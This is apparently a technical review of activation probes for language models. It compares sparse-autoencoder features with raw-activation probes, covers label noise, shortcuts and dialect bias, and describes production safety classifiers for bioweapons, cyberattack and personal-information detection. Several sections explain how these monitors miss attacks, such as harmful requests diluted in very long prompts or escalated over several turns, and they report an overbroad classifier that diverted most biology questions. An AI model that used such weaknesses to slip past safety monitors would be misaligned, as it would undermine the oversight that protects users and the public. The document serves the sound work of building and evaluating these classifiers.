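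With a small training set, selecting features with the labels can easily yield the wrong ones. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 features that are unrelated to disrespect and independent of each other. With 60 posts per class, about 16 of them will show a gap of at least 0.70 standard deviations between the classes by chance. A useful feature with a true gap of one standard deviation would usually still rank in the top 16. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, its gap shrinks to 0.4, and useless features will usually displace it. With 1,024 posts in total, the chance gaps are only about 0.24, so the useful feature would survive. Real SAEs are less prone to this problem than the example suggests, because many of their features are never active on forum posts.

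### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Anthropic published an early test, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in October 2024. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They compared SAE features with raw activations from the middle layer of two models, one of them Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the results as preliminary.

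The classifiers learned from synthetic prompts. On other synthetic prompts, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better. Their largest advantage was on a test set that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Features had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But raw activations did slightly better on a separate dataset called "human".

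The features beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts only with two changes. Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE on extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset except the human one. They also took each feature's largest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its value at the last token, which gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They suspect that the classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic prompts as a result, since using the last token worked better on the human dataset. The translated prompts were also synthetic in origin, so the 0.96 is evidence that features can work in a new language or encoding, but it doesn't show that they work on text from a new source.

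A further result suggests that the features leave out useful information. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier only on the SAE's reconstruction error, and it performed about as well as the others. Adding this classifier's predictions to the features closed the gap with raw activations where there was one. They suggest that the SAE's training penalty may make each feature weaker than it should be, leaving a trace of every feature in the error.

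### The comparison on 113 datasets

A result on one topic might not hold for others, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, ranging from spotting hate speech to predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders.

They wanted to know whether a developer who already has good methods gains anything from SAE probes. They call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. The developer's quiver holds five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the developer picks the method with the best validation AUROC and records its test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues then add SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the choice. If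 $P$ is the original set of methods, the value of the SAE probes is

$$\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P\,\cup\,\text{SAE}} - \text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P}.$$

Adding a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe to the methods a developer can choose from may lower test performance. For example, a developer might choose the SAE probe because it has the highest validation score, 0.95, but it might then score 0.91 on the test data, where logistic regression would have scored 0.93. Comparing the methods by their test scores would hide this risk, because a developer can't see those scores when choosing.

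Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test text differs from the training text, so in those experiments Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC fell slightly |
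| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped at random | No average gain at any rate |
| Shifted test text | Eight datasets, 300 test examples each | Logistic regression did better overall |

Three of the eight shifted datasets have translated prompts, three have altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two are harder versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment.

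With very little data, the developer in this simulation often chose an SAE probe, partly because several methods had perfect validation scores on so few examples and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. They also note that adding several SAE probes to the quiver gives the developer more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly, the SAE probe still did worse on average. They used Llama-3.1-8B to repeat all the experiments except the one on shifted text, and again found no gain.

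A team with only a few examples of disrespect may gain more from collecting additional acceptable posts than from changing the probe's inputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails. When they used 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails, the AUROC of the five best probes rose by an average of 0.045. It rose by only 0.012 on text messages, which the probes weren't trained on.

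SAE probes beat logistic regression on many individual datasets, but they did poorly as the share of wrong labels grew. This contradicts the argument that a probe with fewer weights has less room to fit labeling errors. The penalty on logistic regression's weights may already protect it well enough against randomly flipped labels, in which case an SAE would add little protection.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues only flipped labels at random. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of probe on systematically biased labels, such as those from annotators who misread a dialect. The theory gives little reason to expect SAE probes to do better, since biased labels can lead them to select a dialect feature.

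### The dispute over baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues also suggested two possible reasons why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for features. Bricken and colleagues used a single topic, which might be one of the few where SAE probes do better, and their comparison may have been unfair to raw activations.

Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations in the same way as the features. For a feature, the largest value in a prompt has a clear meaning, since it shows how strongly the concept appeared anywhere in the text. For a single number in an activation it usually has none, because models tend to spread each concept over many of these numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly. They trained a better baseline that learns which tokens to use:

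$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t^\top v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t^\top q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s^\top q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ scores each token for the concept, and $q$ determines each token's weight.

The share of datasets on which SAE probes win depends heavily on the baseline:

| SAE probe | Raw-activation baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
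| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, whichever validates better | Last token or learned weighting, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Much of the SAE classifiers' gain in the middle row comes from using the whole prompt, while the baseline uses only one token. When both can use every token, the SAE win rate falls by more than half.

The win rates are imprecise. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the pooled tests as covering 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% may be a difference of only five datasets. Win rates also don't measure the size of each win. A method that rarely wins can still be the right choice for a particular task, as one report from a production system that favours SAE probes suggests.

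Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a recommendation from Gallifant and colleagues (2025) to treat each feature as only on or off. This made the SAE probes worse. They concede that more work might improve SAE probes, but argue that researchers should put the same effort into the baselines.

### The "living room" feature

Some features that seemed to represent concepts failed on shifted text. For example, one of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. An SAE with 131,000 features has one described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", which by itself has an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64.

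They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the feature's activity on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. So the feature responds to living rooms mentioned in English, and its description is accurate but leaves out the language. A team reading the description would have no reason to expect trouble with French. This failure differs from a shortcut because the feature does track the right concept, but only in text like the English sentences.

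Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether shortcuts explained the poor transfer. They took the eight features with the largest gap between the classes, had OpenAI's o1 rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and removed the least relevant ones. With only the top-ranked feature left, AUROC on the shifted text rose by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for the entailment task. Both gains are much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

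The ranking also shows that a feature's description can be misleading. The feature that o1 ranked last in the living-room task is described as concerning laboratory equipment and materials for scientific experiments, yet it had the highest AUROC of all eight on the French sentences, at 0.65, slightly above the living-room feature. Kantamneni and colleagues don't know why. The description may be wrong, or the French test set may contain a shortcut of its own.

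### What inspection finds

SAE probes could be worth using even if they are no more accurate than probes on raw activations, because a developer can see which features they rely on. For example, if the forum's probe gives a large weight to a feature for swear words, the team can see this in the list of features without first suspecting that swearing matters and collecting posts to test it.

The bioweapons classifier of Bricken and colleagues gave a large weight towards "harmless" to a feature that was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words and headers in italics. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had learned to treat these formatting requests as a sign that a prompt was harmless, which was true of the training data but isn't a safe rule.

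Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One feature had an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. More of the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop, and more of the human texts ended in a space. Another feature separated three sets of news topics with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Some of the 113 comparisons may therefore partly measure how well each method detects length or punctuation.

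But a probe on raw activations led to the same discovery about punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text, and the tokens it scored highest were mostly punctuation marks. The SAE's advantage here is mainly convenience, since public SAEs already come with descriptions and example texts. An SAE also splits a classifier into separate parts, whereas a raw probe gives only one ranking of texts, in which a strong cue can hide a weaker one.

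Even when the right feature is on the list, a reader who trusts its automatic description can miss the shortcut. The description of the punctuation feature, for example, was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Deleting a suspicious feature may not help either. When Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting feature and retrained their classifier, it did worse on several synthetic test sets and no better on the human one. The lower scores don't prove that the deletion was a mistake, because those synthetic test sets contained the same shortcut, but a developer who relied on such scores would probably put the feature back.

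Inspecting the features a probe uses is also less likely to expose a labelling bias than a shortcut. Most people would agree that a feature for italic headers is irrelevant to detecting bioweapons content. But a team that labelled friendly swearing as disrespectful would probably think that a feature for swear words belongs in its probe. Inspection would only help if someone who disagrees with the team saw the list of features.

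### Mislabelled sentences in CoLA

A single feature also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find label errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature, from a million-feature SAE, was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were mislabelled. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. A logistic regression probe trained on CoLA's labels also found such errors, including this one.

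According to the majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the models' votes. On the mislabelled sentences, the single-feature classifier did best, a probe with 128 features came second, and logistic regression on raw activations was clearly last. This is the best evidence that SAE features can protect a classifier from bad labels. The single-feature classifier used the labels only to select the feature and set its threshold, so their errors could have little effect on it.

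However, all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the test set as a whole, and so did the original labels, which were right about 75% of the time. If $a$ is a classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled sentences and $m$ is its accuracy on the mislabelled ones, then

$$0.75\,a + 0.25\,m \approx 0.75.$$

For every three points the single feature gained on the mislabelled sentences, it must have lost about one point on the others. A classifier that got half of the mislabelled sentences right would get only 83% of the rest right. Some of the advantage on the mislabelled sentences is also automatic, because the right answer there is the opposite of the label. Any classifier that fits the labels poorly will do better on these sentences, and a coin toss would get half of them right.

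The feature made about as many errors as the raw probe, but different ones. Using the feature could still be worthwhile for the forum if most of the team's wrong labels were on posts in one dialect. A probe that used it would be fairer to those posters but make more mistakes on everyone else's posts. The CoLA test doesn't show whether this would happen, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not analyse which kinds of sentence had wrong labels.

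### Selecting features on one dataset

The living-room task was about a single phrase. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used SAEs with 131,000 features for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. They searched for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage of text. They then tested these features, one at a time, on four other datasets:

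- **IDK** has questions in the style of SQuAD.
- **BoolQ** has yes/no questions about a passage.
- **Equations** gives values for some variables and asks for a result that may involve an unknown one.
- **Celebrities** asks for the age of a person who is either famous or unknown.

On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe on raw activations was about 90% accurate. Neither approach was reliable on the other datasets, though at layer 31 both did well on the equations dataset. A few features matched the linear probe on IDK and also did well on the celebrities dataset, where the linear probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ.

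At layer 20, the features chosen on SQuAD mostly did worse. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched again using the other datasets, they found good features at the same layer for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities. The SAE therefore had useful features for these tasks that the search with SQuAD labels had missed. Searching with BoolQ could make the results much worse, perhaps because its unanswerable questions are all of one type.

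Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations were no better than the best single feature. Each extra feature came from the same SQuAD ranking, so adding more could easily make the probe fit SQuAD better without helping it capture a general concept.

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that SAEs have some potential and that researchers need better ways to search for features. But finding a good feature for each dataset is different from finding one that detects answerability in general. They suggest that the celebrity questions may depend on features specific to knowledge about celebrities, which would be useless for equations. If so, a search on SQuAD could not find these features, because nothing in SQuAD would distinguish them from others. A developer could find them with labelled examples from the new dataset, but could also use those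 examples to train a probe on raw activations.

The standard ranking may also miss good combinations because it scores each feature separately. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this for steering, which aims to change a model's output. The researchers kept the top half of their selected features and replaced the rest with random features ranked somewhat lower or in the same range. Some of the 32 sets made this way worked better than the original selection, but with that many attempts, a few would probably do so by luck even if the ranking were good. The test also used steering, so it is only weak evidence that better selection would improve probes.

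### Newer SAEs

The results of 2024 and early 2025 might simply reflect immature SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend in probe performance. More recent work gives a better idea of what is wrong with SAEs but hasn't yet produced a clear advantage over raw activations.

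A language model may represent far more concepts than an activation has values, which researchers call superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time. It estimates that a nonlinear method could recover the concepts from about 920 values, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical activation has around 4,000. So a linear probe could in theory miss a concept that a better decoder would find, especially when concepts appear in combinations that were absent from the training data.

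One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes on artificial activations built from known concept vectors, leaving some combinations of concepts out of training. A method that was given the true vectors and searched for the best sparse combination separately for each activation was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. SAEs did no better than linear probes, mainly because they had learned the wrong vectors. Keeping those vectors and replacing only the encoder with the slower per-activation search did not help. When the search method also had to learn its own vectors, it beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind with many more.

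On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the methods performed similarly. Across eight text datasets, average accuracy was 95.8% for the slower method, 95.6% for the raw-activation probe and 94.6% for the SAE. These tests used only text similar to the training data, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language. The theory's prediction about unseen combinations therefore remains untested on real text.

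Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide further evidence that poor probing results are partly due to the SAEs themselves. Their artificial data have 16,384 known features in activations of 768 values, and each feature adds its own vector, as SAE designers assume. They tested five SAE designs with only 4,096 features each, reasoning that SAEs for language models are also too small to hold every concept. None recovered the features perfectly, and probing them gave poor results, as it does with language models. Because the data's features are known and linear by construction, these failures can't be due to noisy benchmarks or to concepts that the model doesn't represent linearly.

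Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found and fixed another defect in SAEs. In many models, a few activation values are so large that almost all the variance lies along one direction. Each time they trained an SAE on such a model, it reconstructed this direction from different features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not reappear in a second training run. In the affected models, removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

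An explanation that changes with the SAE's random starting point is of little use for inspection. However, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. A probe selects features by their relation to the labels, so it may be less affected by the starting point.

With 20 features, the repair changed average classification accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The table shows average accuracy (%) for five of the eight models on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions.

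| Model | Raw activations | 20 SAE features | 100 SAE features | 100 repaired SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

In all eight models, raw activations beat 20 ordinary SAE features by 4.9 to 7.3 points and 100 of them by 1.0 to 4.2 points. A probe short enough to read is therefore noticeably less accurate, at least with these SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained them on only five million tokens, about a thousandth of the number used for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so larger SAEs might lose less. Their tests also used familiar text and the datasets' original labels, so they can't show whether a repaired SAE works better with biased labels or new sources.

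## Reports from systems in production

One working system is an exception to the benchmark results for SAE probes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before passing them on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built and reports that SAE probes outperformed the other probes on real messages. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

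### Rakuten's detector of personal information

The detector runs each message through a separate small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and classifies every token as one of the four kinds of personal information or as none of them. Goodfire could not train the detector on customers' private data, so it used messages generated by a language model. The final test used real messages in English and Japanese. These varied more in format and length than the training messages and contained a different mix of personal information.

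On the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations, and their performance fell much less from synthetic to real data. Probes that learn how to weight the tokens came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse. However, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probes when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens, and better when marking half of an item's tokens was enough. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page promoting its platform, nevertheless lists "best-in-class recall" as an outcome.

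Goodfire also corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels, and SAE probes generally still outperformed probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues had found the opposite, but they flipped yes/no labels, while Goodfire relabelled one kind of personal information as another, such as a phone number as an address. Every corrupted token was still labelled for removal, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when annotators overlook personal information, and none about what happens when they overlook it mainly in one language or format.

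### Why the SAE probes won

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier work. One is that its detector classifies single tokens, while most benchmarks require one answer per text. The detector therefore doesn't have to combine tokens, a step that had put raw activations at a disadvantage in Anthropic's bioweapons test. Skipping that step removes one unfair advantage for SAE features, but it can't explain why they performed better.

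The gap between synthetic and real data is a more likely explanation, and Goodfire thinks this gap may be larger in its study than in earlier ones. But Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers also learned from synthetic prompts, and raw activations did slightly better on the human dataset in that study. Language may matter too. On data like the training set, SAE probes beat raw activations in Japanese and in English and Japanese combined, but not in English alone. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, and Goodfire had trained its SAE partly on Japanese web text. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the comparison between languages is only approximate.

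The choice of classifier may also have favoured the SAE. Goodfire's SAE probe is not linear. It uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the main raw-activation probe uses boosted decision trees. A standard decision tree looks at one input at a time. Suppose personal information moves an activation by four standard deviations in total, spread evenly over 4,096 values. Each value then moves by only

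$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4096}} = 0.0625$$

standard deviations. With equally common classes, a split on one value would classify about 51% of tokens correctly, while a split on a single SAE feature that captured the whole difference would get 98%. Trees combine many splits, so the real disadvantage is smaller, but a linear probe would not have it at all. Goodfire did try logistic regression and kept the classifier that performed best for each kind of input. It doesn't say whether it made that choice on synthetic or real data, and a linear probe that lost on synthetic messages might have transferred better.

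Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that probes on raw activations had beaten SAE probes in many of the company's detection tasks. She attributed the Rakuten result largely to noisy data and said that SAE probes had not won where the data were good. Her account is credible because it runs against the company's interest. A team with clean labels in a well-supported language should therefore not expect SAE probes to have the same advantage.

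### Short training prompts and long inputs

Goodfire cut its messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, partly because probes can have trouble with texts longer than those they were trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The length problem was harder to avoid here because the training prompts were short, but users can attach whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

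A probe that averages its scores over all tokens loses a short request in such a prompt. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 4, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. In prompts of 100 and 900,000 tokens, the averages are

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 50}{100} = 1.5, \qquad \frac{50 \times 4 - 899{,}950}{900{,}000} \approx -1.0.$$

With learned token weights, the problem still occurs, but in longer prompts. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the request has 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one, where the score is −0.74.

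Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05% for a 500-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and then keeps the highest average:

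$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. A harmful passage keeps its high score however long the prompt is, and one stray token usually has to outweigh its neighbours to trigger an alarm. The probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then adds up ten such scores, each with its own weights.

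The table compares it with other methods. The developers chose every probe's threshold without using long prompts.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights in training, highest token in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
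| Highest token in training and in use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Kramár and colleagues write that learned weights cause too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the probe failed by missing almost nine in ten long attacks. They also tested the designs on benchmark datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, where the training and test texts were alike, and learned weights had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the ten-token windows. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have had no reason to avoid learned weights.

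### Varied training data

The new way of combining tokens did not solve the other problems. In some test conversations, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The ten-token probe missed 26% of these attacks. Two other probes missed 3% and 5%, but they flagged 70% and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may be too few.

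Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Their data included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous data breach happened. Security experts labelled the short ones, so the probe learned those experts' distinction between an attack and legitimate security work.

The clearest evidence that varied training data helps comes from long prompts. Adding them to the training data of a probe with learned weights reduced its miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, with no change in how it combined tokens. However, training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Using ten-token windows achieved most of this improvement without the long prompts.

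The paper has no similar comparison for the harmless lookalikes. But such examples helped Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes distinguish attacks from their clean counterparts, raising median AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98.

### False alarms when the target is rare

In the forum example, where 1% of posts were disrespectful, only about one flag in twelve was correct, and the share falls further when the target is rarer. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million messages contain 100 harmful ones, so the numbers of hits and false alarms are

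$$100 \times 0.95 = 95, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999.$$

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500. The ten-token Gemini probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or about one in 143. Blocking every flagged prompt would therefore disrupt many legitimate users.

False alarms do less harm when the response is mild. Rakuten's detector removes the marked text, so a mistake may delete only one harmless word, and the companies could prioritize finding nearly all personal information. Systems that refuse requests commonly send suspicious cases to a second classifier. If the second classifier keeps 95% of the hits and only 1% of the false alarms, about 90 hits and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes.

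Kramár and colleagues pair their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies prompts according to written instructions. The system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and Flash's classification otherwise. Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe (13.5%), but wrongly flagged twice as many short requests about legitimate security topics (14% compared with 7%). Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It was also much cheaper than sending every prompt to Flash.

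Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude models. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger combination of a probe and a classifier. A flag from the first probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable. During one month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. An earlier system without the probe had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

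### Who receives the false alarms

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 10% of the million messages are in a dialect, and the probe is five times as likely to flag a harmless message in that dialect as any other. This is about the ratio in the first of the two tweet classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained in 2019. If $f$ is the rate for everyone else, an overall rate of 1% requires

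$$0.1 \times 5f + 0.9 \times f = 0.01, \qquad f = 0.0071.$$

The false alarm rate is then 3.6% for dialect messages and 0.7% for the rest. Dialect messages are a tenth of the total but account for 3,571 of the 9,999 false alarms, or 36%. If harmful messages are equally common in both groups, about one flag in 377 is correct for dialect users, compared with one in 76 for other users.

A second classifier can make the imbalance worse if it has the same bias. Suppose it wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms on dialect messages and 1% of the others. About 179 false alarms remain on dialect messages and 64 on the others. The total is far smaller, but 74% of the remaining false alarms are on dialect messages. A prompted language model is therefore a risky second check, particularly if the same model labelled the probe's training data.

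Neither the Gemini paper nor Goodfire's post reports false alarms by dialect. The closest production example involves false alarms by topic. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, so false alarms affected people such as patients and students. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In testing, this cut the diversions by about 85%.

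In this case, the burden came largely from the developers' deliberately broad written definition of forbidden content, and it shrank when they changed the definition and the training data. Similar changes could reduce the burden on speakers of a dialect, but only if the developers first noticed who was being flagged. Anthropic describes these classifiers only as smaller AI systems, so they may not be probes.

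### Missed cases and private data

Moderators can check the messages that a probe flags, but they rarely see the harmful ones it misses. In the example with one harmful message in 10,000, a probe that catches 95% of them misses five in every million messages. A reviewer would have to read about 198,000 unflagged messages, on average, to find one. If the probe caught only half of the harmful messages, a reviewer who read 5,000 unflagged messages would find no harmful ones 78% of the time. A random check of that size can hardly distinguish a good probe from a poor one.

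Developers therefore measure misses on examples they have collected or written themselves. The long attacks in the Gemini tests were short attacks that Kramár and colleagues inserted into prompts full of code. The measured miss rates apply to real attacks only to the extent that those attacks resemble the test examples.

The choice of metric can also determine which method looks better. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one number that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, Flash has a lower error than the ten-token probe (2.04% against 2.64%). An earlier version gave misses a fifth of their current weight, and the probe then had the lower error (0.88% against 1.32%). They changed the weights because the earlier ones led to very high miss rates, and they publish both sets of results. If a company published only one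 number, readers could not see how much the comparison depended on its priorities.

Outsiders also can't repeat the key tests, because the Gemini team's user traffic and Rakuten's customer messages are private, for good reasons. This means they can't relabel the examples, retrain the probe and check whether its mistakes come from the original annotators' labels. The companies could do this themselves, for example by having a second group of security experts label the same prompts, but neither report describes such a test.

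## How to test a probe before relying on it for new text

The forum team has its own test data, unlike outsiders studying the Gemini or Rakuten detectors, and a few regulars could relabel all 200 posts in an afternoon. The team should do this first, because most of the later tests compare the probe with the labels and are only as reliable as those labels.

### Why the team's own labels cannot reveal its bias

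Suppose the team has marked some dialect posts as disrespectful. The forum's regulars might agree, or they might find the posts harmless. The team can't find out which from accuracy, AUROC, the false alarm rate for dialect posts or any other score computed from the posts and the team's labels, because the score would be the same in both cases.

Such scores even favour a probe that copies the team's mistakes, as in the theoretical example where annotators mislabel 30% of harmless dialect posts.

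Fairness metrics have the same weakness. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many are calculated as if the evaluation labels were correct, and that researchers often acknowledge the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. In the experiments in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018), no metric could distinguish biased data from a real difference between groups.

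### 1. Audit the labels

The team should first write down what counts as disrespectful. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories that nobody had defined. They read 1,000 pages per category to work out definitions, and seven volunteers then spent about two years checking every label. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The volunteers could see the label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to accept it. To avoid this, the forum's regulars should see neither the team's labels nor the probe's scores.

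The usual measure of agreement between two sets of labels is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of posts on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the sample contains 50 harmless dialect posts, the team marked 15 of them as disrespectful, and the regulars agree with the team about everything else. Then $p_o$ is 0.925, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.85, which most researchers would call excellent. The bias only shows when the team sorts the disagreements by direction and by kind of post. If they were equally likely to go either way, all 15 would go the same way about once in 16,000 times.

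Software can suggest which labels to check first. The best-known method comes from *Confident Learning* by Northcutt and Jiang (2019):

1. Train a classifier on some of the posts and predict the rest, rotating until every post has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the posts that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
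3. Flag a post if its predicted probability for the other class exceeds that class's threshold.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) also describes a simpler rule, which flags every post whose predicted label differs from its given one.

Confident learning assumes that the error rate depends only on a post's true class, and dialect bias breaks this assumption. In the theoretical example, the best possible classifier for the biased labels gives a harmless dialect post a 0.7 probability of being labelled acceptable. The threshold for "acceptable" is

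$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7}{1.7} = 0.88,$$

so confident learning flags none of the wrong labels. The simpler rule flags all of them. But if the team had mislabelled 70% of these posts instead of 30%, the simpler rule would flag the 30% that it had labelled correctly.

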